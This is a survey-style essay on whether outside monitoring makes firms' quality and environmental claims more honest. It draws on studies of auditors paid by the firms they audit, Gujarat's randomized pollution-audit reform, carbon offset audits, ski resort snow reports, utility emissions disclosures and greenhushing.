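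Wu and colleagues compare responsible and profit-driven firms, whereas *The Role of Public Information in Corporate Social Responsibility* lets the number of responsible firms vary with market conditions. It finds that more firms behave responsibly in more transparent markets, and that when competition is stronger, more transparency is needed to sustain the same number of responsible firms. In this model, a firm may even profit from committing in advance not to manipulate information about its practices, for example by partnering with a campaign group.

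## The view that monitors paid by the firm do not deter

A monitor whom the firm chooses and pays may have good reason not to report a false claim it discovers, although the deterrence models assume that it will. If a cannery expects its certifier to pass it whatever the certifier finds in the nets, the detection probability (q) is close to zero however often the certifier visits. The certificate also makes the false claim easier to believe.

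Firms very commonly pay their own monitors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party directly hired its auditor.

### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose a client is worth 50 to an auditor, and an auditor who reports a violation loses the client with probability 0.6. Reporting a violation therefore costs the auditor 30 on average. A lenient auditor keeps the client but loses 100 if somebody rechecks the work and exposes the false report. If rechecks occur with probability r, leniency costs 100r on average, so the auditor has a financial reason to be honest only if r is at least 0.30.

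The threshold for the probability of a recheck rises when the firm can easily find a more obliging auditor. If an honest auditor loses the client with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, the probability of a recheck has to be at least 0.45.

Suppose a regulator assigns auditors at random and pays them from a common fund. The firm cannot drop an auditor for an unwelcome report, so the auditor no longer loses business by reporting honestly. Any real chance of a recheck is then enough to deter false reports.

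This is slightly too optimistic, because careful auditing takes work. If an auditor can save 10 by inventing the readings, r has to be at least 0.10 even under random assignment. The firm may also offer a bribe. In the earlier example, a firm caught lying loses a premium of 10 and pays a penalty of 15, so a false clean report saves it 25 unless a recheck exposes the firm too. The firm would pay up to 25(1 − r) for such a report, while the auditor would want at least 100r to cover the risk. Once r exceeds 0.20, they cannot agree on a price.

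Auditors may be lenient without intending to be. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological work by Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. If that is right, a threat of rechecks might achieve little, because auditors would not realise that they were favouring their clients.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Government inspections had failed to enforce pollution standards, so in 1996 the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit from a certified private firm. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

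The system had several safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Low prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

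Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
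- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system without warning the plants' auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

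| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. In the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution that includes soot. The colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded it.

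The colleges' readings did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' did, which suggests that the auditors' cluster came from false reporting rather than from plants cleaning up just enough to comply. Plants could also have cleaned up temporarily for the auditors, who announced their visits in advance. This may explain some of the gap, but not why the colleges found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just below the limit cost an auditor less than measuring and documenting a very low one. False reporting therefore also hid the good performance of some plants.

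The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Put another way, auditors in the old system reported violations in about 16% of readings when the true figure was 44%, so roughly a third of violations reached the regulator. In the new system, the share was about 86%. (This calculation ignores any compliant readings that auditors wrongly reported as violations.)

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working in the new one. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot fully explain the improvement. The result also suggests that incentives can overcome much of any unconscious loyalty auditors feel towards clients.

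### Cleaner plants, with some doubts

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution barely changed. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

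Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports made every violator more likely to be caught, but the penalty for a small violation was still too low to deter it.

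The result for pollution is less secure than the one for reporting. A few extremely high readings at plants in the old system account for part of it, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily before. The effect is also smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among plants that submitted an audit. About three in ten plants in each group did not submit one in a given year, and the dirtiest plants in the old system may have been especially likely not to.

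Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the new system's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300. These figures rest on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution and include only part of what plants spent to reduce it.

### What the four changes cannot show separately

Every plant in the new system received all four changes, so the experiment does not show how much each one mattered. In the simple example, rechecking 20% of reports would deter an auditor whom the regulator assigns, but not one whom the client can drop. The experiment cannot test this, because every group had either both rechecks and random assignment or neither.

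Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. A fixed fee from a central fund would not stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor if they could still choose one. Unmonitored auditors could simply keep a higher fee or return part of it to the plant. Higher auditor profits are an unlikely explanation for the results, because the new fee was about 21,000 rupees more than the old price, while travel and laboratory work added about 26,000 rupees to the costs of an auditor who had previously invented the readings.

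Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonus began. This comparison was over time rather than randomized, so something other than the bonus may have caused the jump. The bonus alone was probably not enough to deter false reports either, since an auditor who invented readings risked losing at most 17,500 rupees in bonus per audit and saved about 26,000. Auditors may also have feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme.

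### Supply chains and vehicle tests

Clothing brands and other large buyers use private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. These checks can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory under different conditions. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

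These differences look tiny beside those in Gujarat, but Duflo and colleagues compared reports with the truth, while Short and colleagues compared reports with other reports. Auditors may overlook many violations even when the buyer pays, although a brand that fears a scandal has a reason to want to know about them. The choice of who paid was also not random. Buyers nearly always made it, and the auditing company's staff said that a factory's record did not influence the decision, but conditions at a factory could still have changed between audits.

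*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), by the same researchers, argues that their results support rotating auditors and not letting the audited organisation pay them. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone is a weak remedy. Audit firms there already had to leave a plant after three years, but one known for leniency could expect other plants to hire it.

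Competition between auditors can make them more lenient. A driver whose car fails an emissions test can go to a different garage next time, so a strict tester loses business to a lenient one. Short and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bennett and co-authors, who found that testers were more lenient when they faced more competition. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding on credit ratings by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by companies and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

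### Carbon offsets

A company that buys a carbon offset pays for a project, such as protecting a forest, that is supposed to reduce emissions elsewhere. The buyer cannot check whether it does. The project's developer hires an auditor, who must be accredited by a registry, to confirm the reduction. The registry then issues credits that the developer can sell.

In 2025, Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles of the University of Pennsylvania examined 95 carbon projects that had passed their audits. All 95 had overstated their credits, and all were registered with Verra, which Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes as the world's largest voluntary carbon registry. According to Slashdot's *More Than Half of Carbon Credit Auditors Have Signed Off*, over half of currently certified auditors had approved at least one project later found to have overclaimed. Coglianese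 and Giles blame the system more than individual auditors. Giles, a former US Environmental Protection Agency official, argues in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) that the system makes independent reviews impossible.

In *Beyond the Headlines*, the registry Verra objects that the sample contained only projects already known to have overstated credits, 95 of the 2,485 on its register, or just under 4%. The true share of projects with overstated credits could be much higher, because nobody has examined every project closely, but a sample of known failures cannot be used to estimate it.

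The figure for auditors could also be high even if few approvals were wrong. If 4% of approvals were wrong and the errors fell at random, an auditor who had approved 20 projects would have a 56% chance of having approved at least one bad one. The study also has no comparison group of projects whose auditors were paid by someone other than the firm. Some errors may come from the registry's methods for calculating credits, in which case an independent auditor who applied them correctly would make the same errors.

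In a reply that reddmonitor reproduces in *Caveat emptor*, Coglianese and Giles say they are making a narrower claim, that auditors cannot provide the guarantee of integrity that the market says they provide. The 95 projects support that claim but add little to the evidence from Gujarat on whether paying auditors differently would help.

### The case for paid auditors

An auditor with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a false report. If an exposed auditor would lose 400 instead of 100, because other clients would leave too, the probability of a recheck needed to keep the auditor honest falls from 0.30 to 0.075. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. They think reputation works better in markets with only a few auditors, but add that recent American history shows even these markets need regulatory oversight.

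Legal liability could have a similar effect. Sheldon explains that sellers of credence goods have no reason to supply inadequate service if the law makes them pay for it, but that customers may find it hard to prove their case. Offset buyers would have the same difficulty with auditors, since a buyer who never learns whether the forest would have survived anyway has no evidence to take to court. Reputation and liability therefore cannot replace rechecks, because both depend on somebody discovering the false report.

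Professional training may help auditors resist pressure or notice more violations. In the study by Short and colleagues, each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations. On that estimate, about four more courses would offset the difference between audits paid for by the factory and those paid for by the buyer. Graduate degrees had no clear effect.

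Paid auditors also have better access to firms than activists do. Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat kept this access because the law required plants to submit an audit. A firm seeking a voluntary label could refuse an assigned auditor, but it would not get the label if the certifying body insisted on assignment.

When a regulator assigns auditors, some of what they learn about a client over time is lost. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator might assign auditors for several years where this knowledge is expensive to acquire, as in financial auditing. The risk is that returning auditors will report fewer violations, as they did in the supply-chain study, although managers told Short and colleagues that familiarity could make an audit faster.

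### Rules, judgement and who rechecks

Honest auditing may depend on someone rechecking the audits. American accountants used to review one another's audits, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved oversight of public companies' auditors to an independent inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models the choice between peer review and inspection. An auditor decides how hard to examine a project that may be bad, and pays a penalty if a recheck shows that he passed a bad one. A peer reviewer gets a private hint about whether the project is bad, then decides how thoroughly to recheck it. An inspector gets no hint but commits in advance to a level of rechecking, like the regulator that must by law inspect a fixed share of firms.

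An auditor works harder if the inspector has committed not to ease off later. He also works harder if a peer reviewer has a good hint about which audits are suspect, because the reviewer will concentrate on those. Gao and colleagues find that peer review is better for investors than inspection only if the hint is informative enough.

How good the hint must be depends on the investors' loss from a bad project relative to the cost of rechecking, and on the auditor's penalty relative to the cost of his effort. With these ratios at 0.5 and 0.8, the model gives the following results for projects that the auditor has passed.

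| | Probability that a recheck exposes a bad project | Share of bad projects the auditor catches himself |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with no hint | 0.24 | 10% |
| Inspector who commits in advance | 0.32 | 13% |
| Reviewer who always knows which projects are bad | 0.50 | 20% |

In this example, peer review is better once the reviewer knows the truth in just over 6% of cases, even with no hint in the rest. The advantage of commitment is larger when rechecks are expensive or when auditors respond strongly to penalties. A heavier penalty on auditors leads the inspector to recheck more, because the threat of a recheck now has more effect, but it leads the reviewer to recheck less, because the reviewer expects better audits.

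Stricter auditing standards can also restrict auditors' judgement and discourage them from acquiring expertise, according to a 2019 model by Gao and Zhang that Gao and colleagues cite. A detailed checklist makes an audit easier to recheck but may leave the auditor less able to spot problems not on the list.

The auditor in *Audit the Auditors* is tempted only to save effort and does not worry about losing a client, so the model does not directly address who should pay him. It also assumes that the reviewer acts in investors' interests. Real peer reviewers may go easy on colleagues who will later review them, a problem that Gao and colleagues leave to future research. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by using engineering colleges that were not allowed to audit the plants in the study. But Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude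 with the auditors they checked.

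## Whether overstatement falls when outsiders can check

Outside checks can change how firms produce and how often they make claims. Few studies can show whether these checks also bring the claims that firms still make closer to the truth, because researchers usually see only the claim and not the product's actual quality.

### What a convincing test needs

To measure overstatement, researchers need evidence of actual quality that does not come from the firm. They cannot rely on the number of false claims a monitor exposes, because that number also depends on how many claims it checks. Suppose 30 of every 100 claims are false and a monitor checks 10% of all claims, so it exposes 3 false ones. If it then checks 40%, and firms respond by halving their false claims to 15, it exposes 6, twice as many as before.

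The independent measure can be wrong, as long as its errors do not change when monitoring does. A snow gauge that always reads 10% low would make every honest ski resort appear to exaggerate, but a sudden fall in the gap between reported and measured snow would still suggest that resorts were exaggerating less.

To measure the effect of monitoring, researchers also need cases where it changed for reasons unrelated to the firms' honesty. Activists and inspectors tend to go where they expect to find lies, so the most closely watched firms may overstate most even if monitoring reduces overstatement. Researchers also need to compare these firms with similar ones whose monitoring did not change, because fashion, the economy and the law affect firms' claims too.

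Following the same firms over time helps distinguish corrected claims from withdrawn ones. Suppose ten firms make a claim, and five are accurate while five exaggerate by 20%. The average exaggeration is 10%. If three of the exaggerators withdraw their claims, the average among the remaining seven falls to about 6%, although no firm has corrected its figure.

The study of the British emissions rule had a comparison group but no independent measure of the truth. The Gujarat experiment had both, but it tested auditors' reports about plants rather than the plants' own claims.

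### Snow reports

Fresh snow is an experience quality, since skiers see it when they arrive. It is still useful for studying exaggeration because resorts publish a snowfall figure almost every morning and the government measures snowfall independently. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, collected about 56,000 reports from 437 resorts in the United States and Canada over the four winters from 2004–05 to 2007–08.

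On average, the resorts reported 1.40 inches of new snow a day, compared with 1.22 inches in a government model and 1.08 inches at nearby weather stations. Zinman and Zitzewitz describe this as 12–23% more snow than government sources, which seems to use the resorts' figure as the base. With the government figures as the base, the resorts reported about 15% more than the model and about 30% more than the stations.

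Some of the excess may be real, because people build ski resorts on unusually snowy mountains. Zinman and Zitzewitz therefore compared each resort's weekend reports with its weekday reports. They reasoned that exaggerating should earn a resort more at weekends, because more people ski then and more of them choose a resort by its snow. Snowfall hardly varies with the day of the week, yet the resorts reported 0.24 inches more (about 22%) on weekend mornings than on weekdays. The government model showed a difference of only 0.07 inches, which could easily be due to chance. After allowing for the model's figures, the weekend excess was still nearly 0.2 inches.

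The typical resort showed almost no weekend effect, while perhaps 10–15% of resorts added half an inch or more. Rounding probably explains part of the weekend effect. When the government model showed a trace of snow but less than half an inch, resorts were more likely to report some snow if it was a weekend. Resorts could also exaggerate through selective disclosure, using only true figures. Some measure snow at several elevations, so they could publish the mid-mountain figure on weekdays and the summit figure on Saturdays.

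Resorts with more to gain exaggerated more. The weekend excess was about 0.14 inches larger at resorts with slopes for experts, who probably care most about fresh snow. It was also about 0.15 inches larger at resorts without a money-back guarantee. Such a guarantee typically refunds the day's ticket to a skier who gives up after one run, so it works like a self-imposed penalty. Both estimates are only weakly significant, and resorts that already report honestly may be the most willing to offer a guarantee. The evidence on competition between resorts was inconclusive.

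The weekend comparison misses any exaggeration that stays the same all week, so a resort that added two inches every day would look honest. It also provides no direct evidence about monitoring, which was no stricter on one day than another. But it supports the assumption that firms overstate more when the claim premium is larger.

### When skiers could post their own reports

In January 2009, SkiReport.com, a website that republishes resorts' snowfall figures, made it easier for skiers to contradict them. It added a feature to its iPhone app that let skiers post reports from the chairlift, which appeared below the resort's official figure. That March, one skier wrote that a resort claiming 15 inches had received "more like 0".

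In a 2012 working paper, an earlier version of the article, Zinman and Zitzewitz followed the resorts through that winter. Only one American network carried the iPhone at the time, and some mountains had poor reception. They counted a resort as covered if, after the launch, skiers posted at least ten reports about it on subjects other than snow quality. They concluded that exaggeration fell sharply, especially at covered resorts. The weekend excess at covered resorts fell by 0.27 inches relative to the others, or by 0.22 inches after allowing for seasonal patterns.

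However, this fall was almost entirely relative. The table, calculated from the working paper's estimates, shows how much more snow resorts reported at weekends than on weekdays, after subtracting the snowfall that weather stations recorded.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Covered resorts | 0.16 inches | 0.13 inches |
| Other resorts | 0.04 inches | 0.28 inches |

The weekend excess barely changed at covered resorts but grew a great deal at the others. Perhaps the weather stations missed some extra weekend snow in the mountains that winter. If so, the excess should have grown at covered resorts too, and the app may be the reason it didn't. But if something else raised the figures only at resorts with poor reception, the app had very little effect.

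The weekday figures add to the doubt. Relative to other resorts' reports, covered resorts' reports rose by 0.23 inches on weekdays and fell by only 0.04 inches on weekends. An app that discouraged exaggeration would probably have lowered weekday reports too. Zinman and Zitzewitz suggest that covered resorts may have received more local snow or exaggerated more during the week.

In the 2016 article, Zinman and Zitzewitz ended their main sample in 2007–08 and left the app out of the abstract. They still report in a short postscript that exaggeration disappeared after the launch, but they call the evidence "merely suggestive". They explain that resorts with good reception may differ from the rest in other ways, and that other technology, such as slopeside webcams, may have arrived at the same time. The app result therefore hints that monitoring by customers works, but it is weaker evidence than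 the working paper's abstract implies.

The working paper also contains some evidence that skiers had already learned to be suspicious. On weekdays, visits to a resort's website rose with the snow it reported, but at weekends they hardly responded to it. If exaggeration was attracting few customers, even a small extra risk might have stopped it. Buyers of a credence good cannot learn from experience that a claim is false, and they cannot expose it as skiers could.

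### Emissions reports

Some of the best independent evidence on a real credence attribute comes from American utilities in the voluntary greenhouse gas register. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reductions that these utilities reported with their actual emissions, which rose overall. Emissions rose at about 60% of the utilities, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, which describes an earlier version of the study.

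Whether such a claim is true depends on exactly what the company claimed. Kim and Lyon also found that joining the register had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of output. Suppose a utility generates 20% more electricity but emits 5% less carbon per unit. Its total emissions rise by 14%, yet every project it reported may have reduced emissions as described. Comparing its reports with its total emissions shows how misleading the reports were overall, but not whether any one of them was false.

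The register offers little evidence on monitoring. Utilities under pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join, which Kim and Lyon take as a sign that the groups regarded the programme as greenwash. The pressure may have prevented some selective reporting, or it may have discouraged utilities with real reductions to report from joining. Participants also tended to be large firms under strong regulatory pressure, so the utilities that stayed out are a poor comparison group.

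Many more companies now publish environmental reports, but the reports are not necessarily more accurate. By 2008 nearly all of the hundred largest companies in Japan and in Britain had issued one. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, used data from 2004 to 2007 to examine how selectively 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries reported their environmental impact.

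In an earlier version of the study, Marquis and Toffel explain why the answer was hard to predict. Cleaner companies might report more fully because they have less to hide. But dirtier companies have more reason to fear that someone will expose a misleading report, because they attract more attention. The results support the second argument. Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and international norms.

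This fits Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that weak firms under pressure disclose everything, but it is only a correlation. Marquis and Toffel expected more scrutiny in countries with many environmental groups and strong civil liberties. Such countries may also have stricter reporting laws or more demanding investors, either of which could make reports more balanced. Dirty industries may also face more reporting requirements than clean ones. To isolate the effect of scrutiny, researchers would need a case where it increased for some companies but not others, for reasons unrelated to how those companies report.

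### Legislators warned about fact-checkers

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who feels watched. Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites*, did this with nearly 1,200 legislators in nine American states before the November 2012 elections. They sent a randomly chosen group a series of letters warning of the damage to their reputations and electoral prospects if fact-checkers caught them making questionable statements. Other legislators received letters that did not mention this threat, or no letters.

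The warned legislators were substantially less likely to receive a negative rating from fact-checkers or to have their accuracy questioned publicly. The letters changed what legislators expected but not how often anyone checked them, so less checking is unlikely to explain the difference.

But the result rests on few legislators, because fewer than 3 in 100 in any group had their accuracy questioned. Nyhan and Reifler also measured whether a legislator's accuracy was questioned, not the share of statements that were true. A legislator who responded to the letters by saying less in public would have looked more honest.

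Politicians, like firms, have reputations to protect but gain from claims that their audience cannot easily check. But outsiders may have less evidence about firms. A fact-checker can often test a politician's claim about a state budget against public records, while a firm's claim about a supplier's wages may depend on records that only the firm holds.

The letters also went directly to the people who would make the statements. At ski resorts, by contrast, some employees measure the snow and the marketing department publishes the figure, so a warning might never reach whoever rounds it up. The experiment is most relevant to claims that outsiders can check from public documents and that a firm's managers make themselves.

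### Sellers in a laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can observe directly whether sellers are truthful. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play buyers and sellers of an expert service, such as a repair. Each buyer needed either a cheap service or an expensive one and did not know which. The seller knew, chose which service to provide, and then charged for one or the other. Each group of four buyers and four sellers played 16 rounds for money.

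A seller who provided the cheap service but charged for the expensive one in effect made a false claim about quality. The table shows how often sellers did this to buyers who needed only the cheap service.

| Condition | Rate of overcharging |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 88% |
| Competition: buyers can choose among four sellers | 79% |
| Liability: the service must meet the buyer's need | 75% |
| Reputation: buyers can recognise sellers from earlier rounds | 62% |
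| Competition and reputation together | 62% |

Only the two falls to 62% are statistically significant, and even the effect of reputation loses significance when the analysis controls for prices and the other conditions. Overcharging became more common in later rounds, so sellers seem to have learned to exploit buyers' ignorance.

Dulleck and colleagues also tested verifiability, a rule that sellers could charge only for the service they had provided. The rule made overcharging impossible. But sellers still gave the cheap service to 60% of the buyers who needed the expensive one, compared with 53% without safeguards, a difference that could be due to chance. Liability ruled out inadequate service and helped buyers more, although most sellers still overcharged. Under liability, the share of encounters that ended in a sale rose from 45% to 82%.

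None of these conditions involves a third-party monitor. In the reputation condition, buyers could remember how a seller had treated them, but they did not learn how he had treated anyone else, which a monitor could have told them. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their results with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always discovered cheating and reputation had a large effect. The contrast suggests that reputation restrains sellers only if someone is likely to detect the cheating, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

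The buyers are also more like a mechanic's customers than tuna shoppers, because they could tell afterwards whether the service had worked. In their 2017 survey of experiments on such markets, Kerschbamer and Sutter wrote that researchers had mostly studied the conditions that lead to fraud and knew much less about how policy interventions affect it.

### Who discovers false claims

People other than official monitors often discover false claims. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, only 7%. Journalists and industry regulators revealed about 13% each.

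Employees often have information outsiders lack, such as a figure the company measured but left out of its report, but they risk their jobs by revealing it. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. The chance of detection may therefore depend as much on what happens to employees who speak up as on the number of inspectors.

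The study does not show whether exposure made other companies more honest. It also covers only discovered frauds, which may differ from undiscovered ones. Most of the frauds in the study harmed investors, and financial fraud tends to leave traces, because a company that invents profits may eventually run out of cash. A cannery that lies about dolphins won't run out of cash because of the lie, so information from employees may matter even more for credence attributes.

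### An experiment that could settle the question

An experiment could test whether monitoring reduces overstatement by randomly varying how closely outsiders check firms' claims about qualities that buyers cannot verify. Researchers could recruit firms that advertise low factory emissions and have an independent laboratory measure their emissions. They would then tell half the firms, chosen at random, that the laboratory will check a fixed share of their claims and publish the results. After a year, the laboratory would measure every firm's emissions again. If checking makes claims more accurate, the gap between claimed and measured emissions should shrink more among the warned firms.

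If the warning cut the share of firms that overstate from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 580 firms, half of them warned, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the number of plants in the Gujarat experiment. Fewer might be enough if the researchers recorded how much each firm overstated, not just whether it did.

A third group could help separate the deterrence view from the view that firms exaggerate less because they keep records. For this group, the researchers would tell buyers that the firms keep emissions records, but nobody would check the claims. If exaggeration fell here too, buyers' suspicion would be a more likely cause than fear of inspection.

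The researchers would also have to keep measuring emissions at firms that dropped their claims, to find out whether those firms had been exaggerating. They would need to count the remaining claims that had become too vague to check, as when a firm replaced "emissions down 20%" with "cleaner production".

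## Whether firms improve or only change what they say

A monitor that counts false claims cannot tell why they have become rarer. Firms may have improved their products, dropped their claims or reworded them so that nobody can test them. Suppose 100 factories all advertise a 20% cut in emissions, and 60 have achieved it. After a monitor starts checking, false claims fall from 40 to 10. Any of the responses in the table could explain the fall.

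| Response | True claims | False claims | Vague claims | Silent factories | Factories that have cut emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 30 liars cut their emissions | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 30 liars drop the claim | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 30 liars switch to "cleaner production" | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 30 liars and 30 honest factories drop the claim | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

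The share of specific claims that are true rises in every case, from 60% to between 75% and 90%, even when half of the honest factories stop making such claims and no factory becomes cleaner. Researchers need figures for every column of the table to tell the responses apart, but most studies cover only one or two columns.

### Firms that understate what they have done

Greenhushing means deliberately staying quiet about real environmental achievements. It is hard to measure because researchers have to find achievements that the firm does not mention. It is easier to measure among the American utilities in the voluntary greenhouse gas register, because their fuel records show what they emitted.

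Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, followed 54 of these utilities from 1995 to 2003 and compared their reported reductions with their actual ones. A utility that reports a cut of 100,000 tonnes but achieves 80,000 overstates by 20%. One that reports 100,000 but achieves 130,000 understates by 30%, which Kim and Lyon call brownwashing. Most reports were fairly close to the truth. The median utility overstated its reductions by 5.5%, but many understated theirs.

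Growing utilities tended to overstate their emission cuts. Kim and Lyon suggest that these utilities wanted a green reputation because they needed permits to expand. Utilities tended to understate their cuts in states that had deregulated electricity, especially when their profits were low. Deregulation ended utilities' guaranteed return on investment, so they had to worry more about shareholders, who may regard emission cuts as a waste of money. Kim and Lyon cite two studies in which share prices fell by about 1% after companies announced voluntary cuts.

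Activists seem to reduce this kind of understatement, which has nothing to do with fear of them. Kim and Lyon used local membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, as one measure of outside scrutiny. They estimated that average membership removed about two-thirds of the effect of growth on overstatement and just under a third of the effect of low profits on understatement, though the second result is statistically weaker. Scrutiny thus seems to have made reports more accurate by reducing both overstatement and understatement, whereas Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that it makes some good firms say less.

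The study includes only utilities that joined the register, so it cannot show whether scrutiny also led some utilities to report nothing. Changes in electricity sales may also explain part of the pattern. A utility that burns less coal because it sells less electricity will emit less, even without any green projects. If utilities report only the savings from their green projects, those with shrinking sales will seem to understate their reductions, and those with growing sales will seem to exaggerate them. Kim and Lyon allow for changes in emissions, which may remove some of this effect, but probably not all of it.

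### Whether the best companies go quiet

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* looks for the same behaviour among 1,512 large listed companies worldwide between 2003 and 2022. It scores each company from 0 to 1 on its internal actions, using 21 questions such as whether it applies environmental criteria when choosing suppliers. A second score covers external actions, using 24 questions such as whether the company reports its efforts to cut greenhouse gases.

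The study begins with a model in which companies with middling reputations publicize themselves the most. Publicity attracts scrutiny, and critics sometimes find fault even with a well-run company. Suppose critics approve of well-run companies 80% of the time and badly run ones 40% of the time. If outsiders think a company has a 10% chance of being well run, its best level of publicity is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best level rises to 0.09 when that chance is 30% and falls to 0.03 when it is 80%.

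In the study's model, companies with good reputations say little because they have little left to gain and publicity costs money. The study attributes their silence to fear of criticism, but the model doesn't quite support this, because scrutiny improves a well-run company's reputation on average, whatever outsiders believed beforehand.

The data give mixed support to the prediction. In the simplest comparison, companies that did more internally also disclosed more, all the way up the scale, although the increase levelled off. Disclosure peaked and then fell only when the analysis adjusted for each company's disclosure the year before. When the study fitted a curve instead, the turning point was at an internal score of about 0.80, but it dropped to 0.45 after adjusting for both the previous year's disclosure and permanent differences between companies. The average score was 0.41, so the number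 of companies that seem to be greenhushing depends heavily on the method.

Adjusting for past disclosure may also create part of the effect. A company that already reports on 22 of the 24 external items can add only two more, while a less open company can add many. The most active companies could then appear to hold back simply because they already reported on nearly every item.

Both scores also come from Refinitiv's database, which relies heavily on what companies publish. A company that hid its good works thoroughly enough would score low on internal actions too, and the study would miss it.

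Companies with no recent controversies reached the turning point at internal scores 0.05 to 0.13 lower than other companies did. This fits the idea that a good reputation makes a company cautious. But the study does not examine a change in scrutiny, so it cannot show that monitoring caused companies to say less.

### Canada tightens its law and loosens it again

Canada changed its rules on green claims twice in less than two years. Amendments to its Competition Act that took effect on 20 June 2024 required companies to support claims about a product's environmental benefits with adequate and proper testing. Claims about the environmental benefits of a whole business or its activities needed evidence that followed an "internationally recognized methodology", which the law did not define. From 20 June 2025, private parties such as campaign groups could take companies to the Competition Tribunal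 themselves.

Many companies responded by deleting claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, removed almost everything from its website in June 2024. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) reported that many companies had withdrawn or significantly changed their environmental claims because they did not know what the new standard meant and feared lawsuits from activists. Another law firm, MLT Aikins, blamed the competition authority for giving little substantive guidance in the first six to twelve months (*Proposed legislation would scale back "anti-greenwashing" provisions in Competition Act*).

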